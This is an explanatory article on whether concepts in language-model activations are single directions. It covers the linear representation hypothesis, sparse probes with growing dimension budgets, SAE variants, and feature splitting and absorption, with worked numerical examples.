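# Are concepts in neural network activations single directions? What probes with growing dimension budgets show

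## What it means for a concept to be a single direction

The linear representation hypothesis is that a neural network represents a concept, such as past tense or positive sentiment, as a direction in the space of its internal activations. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what neural networks compute and how, rely on it when they read concepts out of a model, change its behaviour by adding vectors to its activations, or break those activations down into parts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) used Google Scholar to count the papers that had used the phrase, and found 16 by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. A large share of the work it sorted assumes the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it. Whether a given concept takes up one direction or several is a narrower question than whether the hypothesis holds, and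 the two are easy to confuse.

### Reading a concept from activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of d numbers called the activation vector. The hidden size, d, is 512 in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to that vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as the shared channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information.

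Each entry of the activation vector is a coordinate, so a vector with d entries is a point in a space with d axes. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. It can run along a single axis, but it usually mixes many of them. The dot product h · w measures how far an activation vector h extends along a direction w. One computes it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

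Take an invented model with d = 4, and suppose that its past-tense direction is w = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Four phrases might give these vectors:

| Phrase | Activation vector h | h · w |
|---|---|---|
| she walks | (1, −1, 2, 0) | −1 |
| she walked | (3, 1, 0, 2) | 3 |
| they argue | (−2, 2, 5, 3) | −1 |
| they argued | (0, 4, 3, 5) | 3 |

Moving a verb into the past adds (2, 2, −2, 2) to the vector, which is four times w, so the dot product with w rises from −1 to 3. A threshold of 1 on the dot product sorts all four phrases correctly, but no threshold on a single coordinate does. For example, past tense raises the first coordinate, yet that coordinate is 1 for the present-tense "she walks" and 0 for the past-tense "they argued". Changing the subject and verb shifts every coordinate by 3, which is more than the shift of 2 from tense, but the shifts of 3 cancel in the dot product with w.

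In a real model, nobody knows w beforehand. A researcher collects labelled sentences, records their activation vectors, and fits a linear probe, which is a set of weights chosen so that the weighted sum predicts the label. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a yes-or-no version, in which the weighted sum is a logit, a number that the probe converts into the probability that the concept is present.

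Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for directions without labeled data. An SAE is a small network trained to turn each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original vector from that list. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature, with a value and a direction. The value is how active the feature is on the current input. To rebuild the vector, the SAE multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds up the results. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to work out which concept, if any, it corresponds to.

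### The hypothesis and its versions

The idea that a concept is a direction goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language software assigned to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into the definition that most later work cites, which calls a representation linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space". Each feature i has a direction W_i, and when several features are active with strengths x_1, x_2 and so on, the activation vector is x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … . A feature here is roughly a property of the input. It can depend on the text in any way, however complicated, because only the step from feature strengths to activation vector has to be linear.

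They also give reasons to expect this. Most of the computation in a neural network is linear, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Retrieving a feature stored in another format would take several layers.

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or the vast majority this way. He judged the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one speculative, because finding many linear features tells us little about features that the search method would miss. In a later review of the post, Smith said he had been too cautious and should have called the "strong feature hypothesis" wrong, though his use of that term also includes the assumption that each direction has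 a single meaning a person can understand. In the evidence that Barez and colleagues assemble, successful probes, steering along single directions and SAE features support the weak hypothesis, while features that need several dimensions or nonlinear operations count against the strong one. Neither hypothesis settles whether a particular concept, such as tense, is represented as a direction.

A different division concerns what the direction is supposed to do. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three claims in circulation under the one name:

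- Subspace: the differences between matched pairs, such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king", all lie along a common line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read off the value of the concept, for instance whether the output will be in French.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the value of the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Of the three claims that Park and colleagues distinguish, about subspaces, measurement and intervention, only the subspace claim includes the word "one-dimensional". They also prove links between the three. Before it outputs a word, a language model scores each candidate by the dot product of a context vector λ with a vector γ for that word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the differences for all word pairs that differ in the same concept point the same way, a single direction measures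 the concept in every context, up to a positive scale that can vary from pair to pair. Intervention uses a different vector, in the space of context vectors. Adding it to λ raises the probability of the target value and does not affect concepts that can vary independently of the target. Park and colleagues show that the two vectors coincide under a suitable redefinition of angles and lengths, which they call the causal inner product.

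These theorems cover only concepts with two values. Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems also hold only at the last layer, just before the model scores words, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to concepts with more than two values, representing them as polytopes, flat-sided figures with a corner for each value. If three of the corners do not lie on a line, the concept takes more than one direction to represent.

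A probe's weights can also differ from the direction along which the model stores the concept. Park and colleagues give an example in which French text happens to be mostly about men, so a probe for gender could also pick up on whether the text is French. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the difference explicit by giving each feature a representation vector, which the model adds when the feature is present, and a probe vector, which reads the feature back. For a clean reading, the probe vector for one feature should be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the others. In the four-number example, adding the first two coordinates gives 0 for both present-tense phrases and 4 for both past-tense ones, so the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) make a perfect probe even though tense changes all four coordinates.

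A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use this to store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. The drawback is interference, meaning that an active feature slightly changes the readings of others. Interference is a minor problem if most features are absent most of the time. In their smallest demonstration, a network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were always active, it learned the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Garg and colleagues worked out how large the hidden size must be for linear probes to recover every feature. For m features of which at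 most s are active at once, a hidden size on the order of s² log m is enough, and they prove that it can't be much smaller. Squaring the number of stored features thus only doubles the required hidden size, whereas doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples it. Superposition does not by itself make any concept multi-dimensional, because each feature still has a single direction.

### Why "linear" does not entail "one-dimensional"

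*Toy Models of Superposition* defines each feature as having one direction, and many readers took one-dimensionality to be part of the hypothesis. After other researchers reported multi-dimensional features, Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had combined two separate claims, one that features are one-dimensional and the other that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He described linear behaviour as having two properties. The vectors of features that occur together add up, and a feature's vector grows longer in the same direction as the feature becomes more intense.

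A feature with several dimensions can still add to other features and scale with intensity. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week around a circle in a plane of its activation space, and represents sentiment as a direction perpendicular to that plane. The vector for a cheerful Tuesday is then the Tuesday vector plus the sentiment vector, and emphasizing Tuesday more strongly lengthens the Tuesday vector. Yet one direction does not capture the day. Measuring position along the axis that passes through Monday gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value. Tilting the axis separates them, but then the values do not follow the order of the week, and some lie close together. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) shows circles of this kind in GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, for days, months and the years of the twentieth century.

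In his note, Olah points out that a researcher who asks about one fixed property ("is it Tuesday?") will still find a direction for it, pointing from the centre of the circle towards Tuesday. He describes a multi-dimensional feature as something like a continuous collection of one-dimensional ones. A yes-or-no probe has one list of weights, so it returns one direction whatever the concept's shape. Its success therefore supports linearity but doesn't show how many dimensions the concept has.

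Olah cares much more about whether features are linear than whether they are one-dimensional. He expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change if some features turn out to have several dimensions, but thinks a failure of linearity would reopen basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights. He also says he does not know whether his definitions will last.

Other formulations already allowed a concept to have several dimensions. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses what it calls the linear subspace hypothesis, which it traces to a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The hypothesis is that all the information about a concept, such as grammatical number, lies in some linear subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart through the origin. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*,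 treat the one-dimensional feature as the special case where the subspace is a line. An invertible linear change of coordinates turns lines into lines and planes into planes, so researchers have to state and support the number of dimensions as a separate claim.

### Three quantities that go by the name of dimension

Even with that settled, "the dimension of a concept" can refer to any of three numbers.

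The dimension of a concept can refer to three things. The first is the number of coordinates or SAE features that a probe uses. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe whose weights may be nonzero on at most k of them, and k is its dimension budget. The figure of about ten that Mueller and colleagues report is a count of this kind. The second is the rank, the number of independent directions needed to capture the concept. The third is the shape that the concept's values trace out in activation space, which may be separate points, a line, a closed loop, or a curved sheet.

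The budget can exceed the rank by almost the full width of the model. Suppose that in a model with d = 512, past tense shifts the activation vector by a length of 6 along a direction whose entries are all 0.044 or −0.044 (one divided by the square root of 512), and that the rest of the text adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate. Tense has rank one, but it moves any single coordinate by only 0.27, which is small compared with the noise. With equal numbers of past and present sentences, the best possible probe performs as follows:

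| Coordinates the probe may use | Share of sentences it classifies correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 512 | 99.9% |

If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along the tense direction, a probe that uses only the first coordinate gets 99.9%. The rotation changes the budget from 512 to 1, but it doesn't change the concept, its rank or the geometry of the activations.

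This would be a mere trick if the original axes had a special status, and in some parts of a network they do. Inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks (MLPs), a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives features a reason to line up with the axes. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and keep the word "neuron" for its coordinates. The residual stream is one of their examples of a space without one. Their argument is that one could apply an invertible transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, and the result would be an identical model with entirely different coordinates. Yao and colleagues draw the general lesson that a quantity which changes under such a rewriting belongs to the description and not to the model. Rank survives the rewriting. The number of coordinates that a probe needs does not. (Usage varies here: Mueller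 and colleagues label the raw activation vector "Neuron" in their comparisons.)

The number of SAE features for a concept depends on the particular dictionary the SAE learned, not on the choice of axes. An SAE may spread one concept over several features that each cover some of its cases, which researchers call feature splitting. Ten such features span at most ten dimensions, and they may amount to fewer than ten independent directions because their directions can be nearly parallel.

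The dimension of a concept's shape can differ from its rank. The days in the example above lie on a circle, which is one-dimensional because a single number, the angle, fixes a position on it. The circle spans a plane, so the rank is two. If that plane is tilted against all the axes, the most accurate probe for the day may use all 768 coordinates in GPT-2-small. Three papers could therefore correctly report the dimension of this concept as 1, 2 and 768, depending on whether they measure the shape, the rank or the number of coordinates used.

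### What it takes to test a claim of linearity

Lee and colleagues object that the weak hypothesis, as most papers use it, cannot be falsified, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the "some" features it covers. They argue that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in that model, the feature and the dataset. Their survey shows that changing any of these can reverse the result.

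Whether a concept appears to be linearly represented can depend on how it is defined. In a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. With the same model and games, the same kind of probe distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The choice of data can matter as much. GloVe word embeddings scored 75% on one set of analogy questions and below 30% on a larger one.

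Their own definition fixes the model, the layer, the data, a label for each input, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if Wh + b predicts the label with an average error of at most ε for some matrix W and offset b. Whether the model uses the information the probe reads is a separate claim, tested separately. The definition concerns linearity in Olah's sense because it doesn't limit the rank of W. For a yes-or-no label with a single output score, W has one row, so its rank cannot exceed one. For a label with seven values and a score for each, the classification can depend on up to six independent directions, though two are enough if the values sit on a circle.

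Calling a concept a single direction is thus a stronger claim than calling it linearly represented, because a W of rank one must meet the tolerance ε. Whether a concept qualifies can depend on ε. If one direction gives 90% accuracy and three give 95%, the concept is one-dimensional when 90% is required but has two or three dimensions when 95% is required.

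## The experiment: sparse probes allowed more and more dimensions

Allowing a probe more and more dimensions and tracking its score shows directly how much the extra dimensions add. Mueller and colleagues did this in December 2025, counting the dimensions in coordinates or SAE features, and published the paper in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. They mainly studied whether methods that find a concept also keep it apart from other concepts that tend to occur with it. As a side question, they ran sparse probes to test a common assumption in work with SAEs, that one feature is enough to detect a concept and to control it, though the probes test only detection.

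### Sentences with known labels

To score a probe, one has to know which concepts each sentence contains. Mueller and colleagues therefore wrote a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules from which a program generates sentences by choosing among alternatives at random. If the domain is news and the sentiment positive, the subject may become "the successful team" or "the innovative company". If the domain is fantasy and the sentiment negative, it may become "the evil sorcerer". Most of the rules that produce words offer more than ten alternatives. The grammar gave about 382,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, each with a label for four concepts:

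| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | active, passive |
| Tense | present, past |
| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | news, science, fantasy, other |

"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science.

They then turned each value into its own yes-or-no label, for eleven labels in total. They did this because their score compares a label with a single number, and they did not want to penalize a concept with several values for needing more than one number. This removes one known source of extra dimensions before the experiment starts. For example, a probe only has to detect whether a sentence is about science, which is easier than identifying which of four domains it belongs to.

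The grammar also let them make two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often than chance in the data used to train the SAEs and probes. In the test sentences the concepts vary independently, so a probe that confuses the two scores lower.

### What each kind of SAE is suited to

Mueller and colleagues chose Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B because other researchers had released SAEs for both. They took activations from the middle of each model (layer 3 in Pythia and layer 13 in Gemma) and compared the raw coordinates with the features of several kinds of SAE.

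Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain in *Projecting Assumptions* why the kind of SAE matters. Each SAE feature is active in some region of activation space and zero everywhere else. For a feature to represent one concept, its region has to match the concept's region, and the SAE's design restricts which shapes the feature's region can have.

- **ReLU SAEs** compute a weighted sum for each feature and replace negative results with zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so this design suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest.
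- **Top-K SAEs** compute similar sums but keep only the K largest, here 128, and set the others to zero. (K has nothing to do with the probe's budget k.) The features compete with one another, which gives them pyramid-shaped regions and suits concepts that differ in angle. Since the number of active features is the same for every input, the design also works best if all concepts have the same number of dimensions.
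- **SpADE SAEs** give each feature a point in activation space. A feature's value depends on how close the activation vector is to that point, and a function called sparsemax sets the features with distant points to zero. Hindupur and colleagues designed this kind for concepts that no flat boundary separates and that differ in their number of dimensions.
- **Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs)** work on the difference between the activation vectors of two sentences. They rebuild it from a few features, on the theory that two sentences differ in only some of their concepts.
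- **Publicly released SAEs** come from training on large collections of natural text. For Pythia this is a ReLU SAE, and for Gemma it is one from Google's GemmaScope collection.

Mueller and colleagues trained the first four kinds themselves, on the generated sentences. They trained the SSAEs on the final layer because the theory behind SSAEs predicts the clearest linear structure there. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison less clean, but the other kinds did worse on the final layer in pilot runs.

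The design can also affect how many features a concept needs. A SpADE feature covers only the neighbourhood of a point, so a concept that fills half of the activation space may well need several features, even if a linear probe could detect it with a single direction.

### How a k-sparse probe works

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, proposed sparse probing as a way to locate the neurons that respond to a given property of the text. They probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models. Researchers choose the neurons by ranking the coordinates with some quick measure and keeping the top k, then train an ordinary probe on those. They can't try every combination, because there are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 10 coordinates out of 512.

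In the version that Mueller and colleagues used for their budget curves, the steps are as follows:

1. Pick one yes-or-no label, such as "domain is science", and balance the training sentences so that half are yes and half are no.
2. Train a logistic regression on all coordinates or SAE features with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights and pushes many of them to zero.
3. Keep the k entries with the largest absolute weights and discard the rest.
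4. Train a new logistic regression on those k entries, with an L2 penalty. This grows with the squares of the weights, so it keeps them small without forcing them to zero.
5. Run the probe on the test sentences and compute the correlation between its logit and the label.
6. Repeat this for the other labels, average the correlations, then raise k and start again.

They also tried a simpler way to choose the entries. They computed each entry's average value in the yes sentences and in the no sentences, then kept the k entries with the largest difference between the two averages.

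The two rankings can disagree because the difference of means scores each coordinate separately. Suppose coordinates 1 and 2 both equal the tense signal plus the same noise, and coordinate 3 contains only that same noise. With a budget of two, the difference of means selects coordinates 1 and 2, which are identical, and leaves out coordinate 3, whose average does not depend on tense. Yet subtracting coordinate 3 from coordinate 1 gives the tense signal exactly, and a regression on all three coordinates can find that combination.

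In Pythia-70M, Mueller and colleagues found that the L1 method gave higher scores at small budgets and that the difference of means generally overtook it somewhere between k = 5 and k = 10. Gurnee and colleagues had found the opposite order. Their scores are F1 values, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that the probe finds:

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 |
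|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 |
| L1 regression | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 |
| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 |

Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over seven models and many more properties, used a different score, and probed neurons inside the MLPs. In any case, neither method is reliably better, and the margins in their table are small. In the bottom row, even neurons picked at random give better scores as k grows, so a rising curve doesn't show that the added neurons have any special connection to the concept.

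The choice of method affects the shape of the curve near k = 10. Mueller and colleagues used the L1 method because they cared most about small budgets, but past the crossing, the difference of means picks better entries, at least in Pythia. The L1 curve therefore understates what larger budgets can achieve, and using the better method at each k would make the curve flatten less in that range. A quick ranking can also miss the best set of k entries, so each point on such a curve is roughly a minimum for what k entries can do.

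### From logits to the mean correlation coefficient

The vertical axis shows the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For a probe, it measures how strongly the logit correlates with the label across the test sentences. To score an SAE without a probe, Mueller and colleagues find the single feature that correlates most strongly with the label in the training data, then measure that feature's correlation with the label on the test sentences. Gurnee and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different measure, the Matthews coefficient.

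The MCC averages the correlations over each concept's labels and then over the four concepts. Each concept therefore contributes a quarter of the MCC, each tense label an eighth, and each domain label a sixteenth.

An MCC below 1 does not mean that the probe makes mistakes. The label takes only two values, whereas the logit also varies among sentences that share a label, and that variation lowers the correlation. If the logits of the yes and no sentences form two bell curves of equal width, and there are equally many of each, accuracy and correlation go together like this:

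| Accuracy | Correlation of logit with label |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.79 |
| 95% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 0.95 |

A probe's correlation can therefore keep rising after its accuracy has nearly reached its maximum, because the probe is pushing the two groups further apart.

In both models, each linear probe that could use the whole activation vector detected its own value with close to 100% accuracy. It did no better than chance on the other three concepts, and worse than chance on other values of its own concept, since a sentence about science is never about news. A weighted sum of the activations at these layers is therefore enough to detect each value, so any shortfall at small k comes from the dimension budget or the SAE.

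Single SAE features did much worse than the full probes. Among the SAEs, SSAEs had the highest MCC, and Top-K SAEs also did well, though less so on positive sentiment. SAEs trained on the generated sentences generally scored about as well as the released ones, but SSAEs beat the released SAE in Pythia, though not in Gemma, and the released SAEs were far better at picking out past tense, especially in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who knows in advance which concept to look for should use a supervised method such as a probe.

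Correlations between concepts in the training data did less harm than one might expect. The scores of the full probes and SpADE SAEs stayed fairly steady until the correlation between science and positive sentiment passed 0.5, and those of SSAEs stayed fairly steady until the two concepts always occurred together. In a second test, with past tense and passive voice correlated, the full probes' scores fell sharply once the correlation reached 0.9.

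### Many features for one concept

To find out why single features fell short, Mueller and colleagues used four of the five scores for learned representations defined in *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022). Two of these start from a table of importances, which records how much each feature contributes when a probe predicts each concept.

**Disentanglement** is 1 if each feature matters for only one concept and 0 if each matters equally for all of them. **Completeness** is the counterpart for concepts. It is 1 if a single feature does all the work of predicting a concept and 0 if every feature contributes equally. For a concept j and a dictionary of L features,

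C_j = 1 + Σ_i p_ij log_L p_ij,

where p_ij is feature i's share of the total importance for that concept. If m features share the work equally, this comes to 1 − log_L m. In a dictionary of 10,000 features, ten equal contributors give a completeness of 0.75, and it takes a hundred to bring it down to 0.5.

**Informativeness** measures how well a probe can predict the concept from all the features together. Mueller and colleagues use the probe's accuracy. **Explicitness** depends on how complex the probe has to be. To calculate it, one trains a series of probes of increasing capacity, such as decision trees of increasing depth, and plots their error. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls linearly from a baseline to the best possible value as capacity grows.

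All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, and relatively low on completeness. Mueller and colleagues take this to mean that feature splitting is widespread, with most features responding to only one concept but each concept generally spread over many features. Explicitness can still be high because it depends on the probe's capacity, and a linear probe counts as simple even if it uses every feature in the dictionary.

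The high explicitness is weaker evidence than it seems, because wide representations tend to get high scores. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on images that vary in seven known ways. Explicitness was 0.71 for an autoencoder with 7 entries and 0.93 for one with 500. They attribute the difference to the extra parameters a linear probe has when it gets more inputs. SAE dictionaries are much longer than the list of eleven labels, so they have the same advantage. Mueller and colleagues leave out the fifth score, size, which is meant to show this trade-off between size and explicitness.

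Low completeness also does not show how many features a probe needs. A probe with access to thousands of features may spread its weight over a hundred largely redundant ones when five would have worked nearly as well. The sparse probes address this directly because they are limited to k features.

### The budget curves

In Gemma, the curves for Top-K, SpADE, SSAE and the released SAE begin to flatten at around ten features. With that budget, the probes recover most of the correlation that a probe on the full activation vector achieves. Top-K SAEs and SSAEs give the best scores for a given number of features k, and the ranking of the SAE types mostly stays the same up to k = 50. For Pythia, Mueller and colleagues report that the curves also tend to level off at around ten features.

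ReLU SAEs are the exception. Their curves are still climbing between 10 and 50 features, and at the same k they do no better than raw coordinates. One possible reason is that these particular SAEs were hardly sparse at all. Mueller and colleagues report the following shares of features at zero, where a range covers SAEs trained on data with different correlations between concepts:

| SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
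|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 54–59% | about 50% |
| Top-K | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| SpADE | 59–67% | 96–97% |
| SSAE | about 99% | 91–92% |
| Publicly released | 99.8% | 99.6% |

An SAE that keeps half of its features active on every sentence is under little pressure to dedicate a few features to a concept. The ReLU function itself is probably not the cause, since the released SAE for Pythia also uses it and is extremely sparse. But sparsity cannot be the whole explanation, because SpADE SAEs in Pythia were almost as dense as the ReLU ones, and Mueller and colleagues do not mention a similar lag there. Keeping few features active also has a drawback. Top-K SAEs in Gemma, which do very well at small k, reproduce only about 78% of the variance in the activations, compared with nearly 99% for ReLU SAEs.

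In Gemma, probes on raw coordinates need more than ten dimensions before their performance levels off. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because residual vectors, unlike SAE features, are not trained to be sparse. The residual stream also lacks a privileged basis, which is why Gurnee and colleagues probed MLP neurons instead. However, probes on raw coordinates do far better in Pythia than in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because ten coordinates make up 2.0% of Pythia's 512-dimensional activation vector but only 0.4% of Gemma's 2,304-dimensional one.

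Gurnee and colleagues had seen a bend of this kind in 2023. When they probed the MLP neurons of Pythia 1B for compound words such as "social security", the error fell steadily as k grew and then stopped falling. They thought it plausible that the bend indicates how many neurons the model uses for the feature. But the bend's position can vary enormously. When they probed for false statements, small budgets did poorly and the score kept improving until k was about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. They suspected that this probe was detecting some sign of an unexpected word instead of falsehood.

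In the first version of the paper, Mueller and colleagues cautiously conclude from their curves that assuming one dimension "may often be insufficient", even for relatively simple concepts. In a revised version, they write that this assumption "may often yield suboptimal results". In their discussion, they go a little further and say that the concepts themselves may have an intrinsic dimension greater than one. They would not find this surprising for a concept as varied as science or positive sentiment, and they leave testing it to future work. A higher intrinsic dimension does not follow automatically from the curves, since each of the nearly perfect full probes predicts its label from a single direction.

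Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four concepts, all categorical, and that the generated text is far narrower than what SAEs normally train on. They also studied only two small models. The grammar may have influenced the count too. It expresses positive sentiment through interchangeable words and phrases such as "praised", "with remarkable success" and "beyond expectations", which an SAE may split among several features. Tense and voice depend on the verb's form and might need fewer. The published curves don't show whether this is true, because only science and positive sentiment are plotted separately, and tense and voice appear only in the average.

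## What a plateau at ten dimensions does and does not show

Mueller and colleagues write in their appendix on Pythia that convergence at around ten dimensions suggests that the assumption of one-dimensionality "may not often hold in practice". Whether this follows depends on what counts as a dimension in the budget, which differs between raw coordinates and SAE features.

### A sparse probe on raw coordinates is one direction

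A sparse probe for a yes-or-no label has one list of weights, so on raw coordinates it reads a single direction whatever its budget. The budget limits which directions are possible. With k = 1, the direction has to be an axis. With k = 10, it can mix ten axes, and the full probe can mix all of them.

The curve for raw coordinates therefore shows how many axes a good direction combines. It cannot show that a concept needs a second direction, because no probe on the curve uses two. When Mueller and colleagues use the MCC elsewhere in the paper, they rely on single directions by assuming that each concept value is a linear function of the activation vector. They support this assumption with the near-perfect accuracy of the full probes.

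But an accurate full probe does not show that the model stores a concept along a single direction. Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that a model stores features linearly, and that later layers can read them linearly. They leave open when the second could hold without the first. Even when storage is linear, the model can use more directions for a concept than the probe does. For example, a model might mark praise with one direction when a verb expresses it and with a perpendicular direction when an adverb does. A probe along the sum of these directions would respond to both kinds of praise, even though the probe uses only one direction and the model uses two.

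### The curve for a concept with exactly one direction

A short calculation shows what the curve would look like if a concept had only one direction. In this idealised model, half of the sentences express the concept, and expressing it shifts the activation vector by a distance D along a unit vector v. Everything else about a sentence adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate. The probe may use k coordinates, and the squares of v's entries at those coordinates add up to s, out of a total of 1 for all coordinates.

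Because the noise is the same everywhere, the best weights are v's own entries on the chosen coordinates. The correlation follows in three steps:

1. The average logit differs by Ds between the two groups of sentences. Within each group, the noise gives the logit a variance of s.
2. Dividing the logit by √s, which does not affect the correlation, turns the gap into D√s and the variance into 1.
3. Two equally large groups whose averages lie D√s apart have a variance of D²s/4 between them. The squared correlation is this variance divided by the total variance, D²s/4 + 1.

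Multiplying both by 4 and taking the square root gives

r = √(D²s / (D²s + 4)).

Now let v point in a random direction in a space with 512 dimensions, the hidden size of Pythia-70M, and let D be 7. If the probe picks the coordinates where v has its largest entries, the average results are as follows:

| Budget k | Share s | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 84% |
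| 10 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 99% |
| 512 | 1 | 0.96 | over 99.9% |

The concept has one direction by construction, yet the correlation rises steeply over the first ten coordinates and slowly after that. So a curve that rises and then flattens is not evidence against a single direction. Its shape depends on how v is oriented relative to the axes. If v lay along one axis, the correlation would be 0.96 from k = 1 onwards. If all of v's entries were equal in magnitude, the correlation would be 0.44 at k = 10 and 0.74 at k = 50.

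Real noise differs between coordinates and is often correlated. If it is the same in both groups, the formula still holds when D²s is replaced by the squared gap between the groups' average logits, measured in units of the logit's noise, for the best probe on those coordinates. An extra coordinate cannot shrink this gap, because the probe can give it a weight of zero. The finding that raw coordinates in Gemma need a budget of more than ten is therefore what we would expect if each label had a single direction tilted against the axes, but it would also fit other arrangements.

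### Why one SAE feature may not be enough

This argument does not apply to SAE features, because they are nonlinear functions of the activation vector. For example, the features max(0, x) and max(0, −x) add up to |x|, which no weighted sum of coordinates can equal. A probe on ten SAE features can respond to more than one direction, so its success could in principle reflect a concept with several dimensions.

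In the SAEs that Mueller and colleagues tested, the curves contradict the assumption that one feature is enough for detection. Several features together track the label much better than the best single one. Anyone who monitors a concept through one SAE feature should expect worse detection than with several, whatever the reason for the difference.

A single direction predicts each label almost perfectly, so an SAE could have learned a feature along it. Conclusions about the concept depend on why it did not, and most of the possible explanations are compatible with a concept that has only one direction.

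In feature splitting, several features divide a concept's cases among them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that such features should barely overlap, because an input in the overlap would activate several of them, which the sparsity constraint discourages. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a simple example in a GemmaScope SAE, where one feature responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". A sparse probe for "starts with L" improves markedly when it can use two features instead of one.

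Splitting can go much further than this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Makelov and colleagues of how GPT-2-small tracks the position of a name in a sentence. The SAE spread this yes-or-no attribute over at least ten features, which responded to small, mostly separate groups of prompts with no apparent meaning. The same study shows that an SAE's training objective can favor splitting even when the data has no finer structure. In a test on data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, a randomly built dictionary with 1,000 features had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two.

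If splitting were the whole explanation, the sizes of the pieces would determine the shape of the budget curve. Suppose half of the sentences express a concept, each split feature has the value 1 on its own cases and 0 elsewhere, and the probe's features cover a share c of the cases. The correlation is then √(c / (2 − c)). With ten equal pieces, it is 0.23 for one feature, 0.58 for five, 0.90 for nine and 1 for ten, so the curve rises until the tenth feature and then flattens abruptly. If the largest piece covers half of the cases and each further piece covers half of the rest, the correlation is 0.58, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.94 for one to four features, so the curve flattens gradually. The gradual bend that Mueller and colleagues found suggests unequal pieces, although averaging over labels with different numbers of pieces would also smooth out an abrupt bend.

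A related problem is absorption, in which a feature for a general concept fails to fire on some cases because a more specific feature covers them. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seems to mean "starts with S" but doesn't fire on the word "short". A feature for "short" fires instead, and its direction includes a small component of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect after they removed that component.

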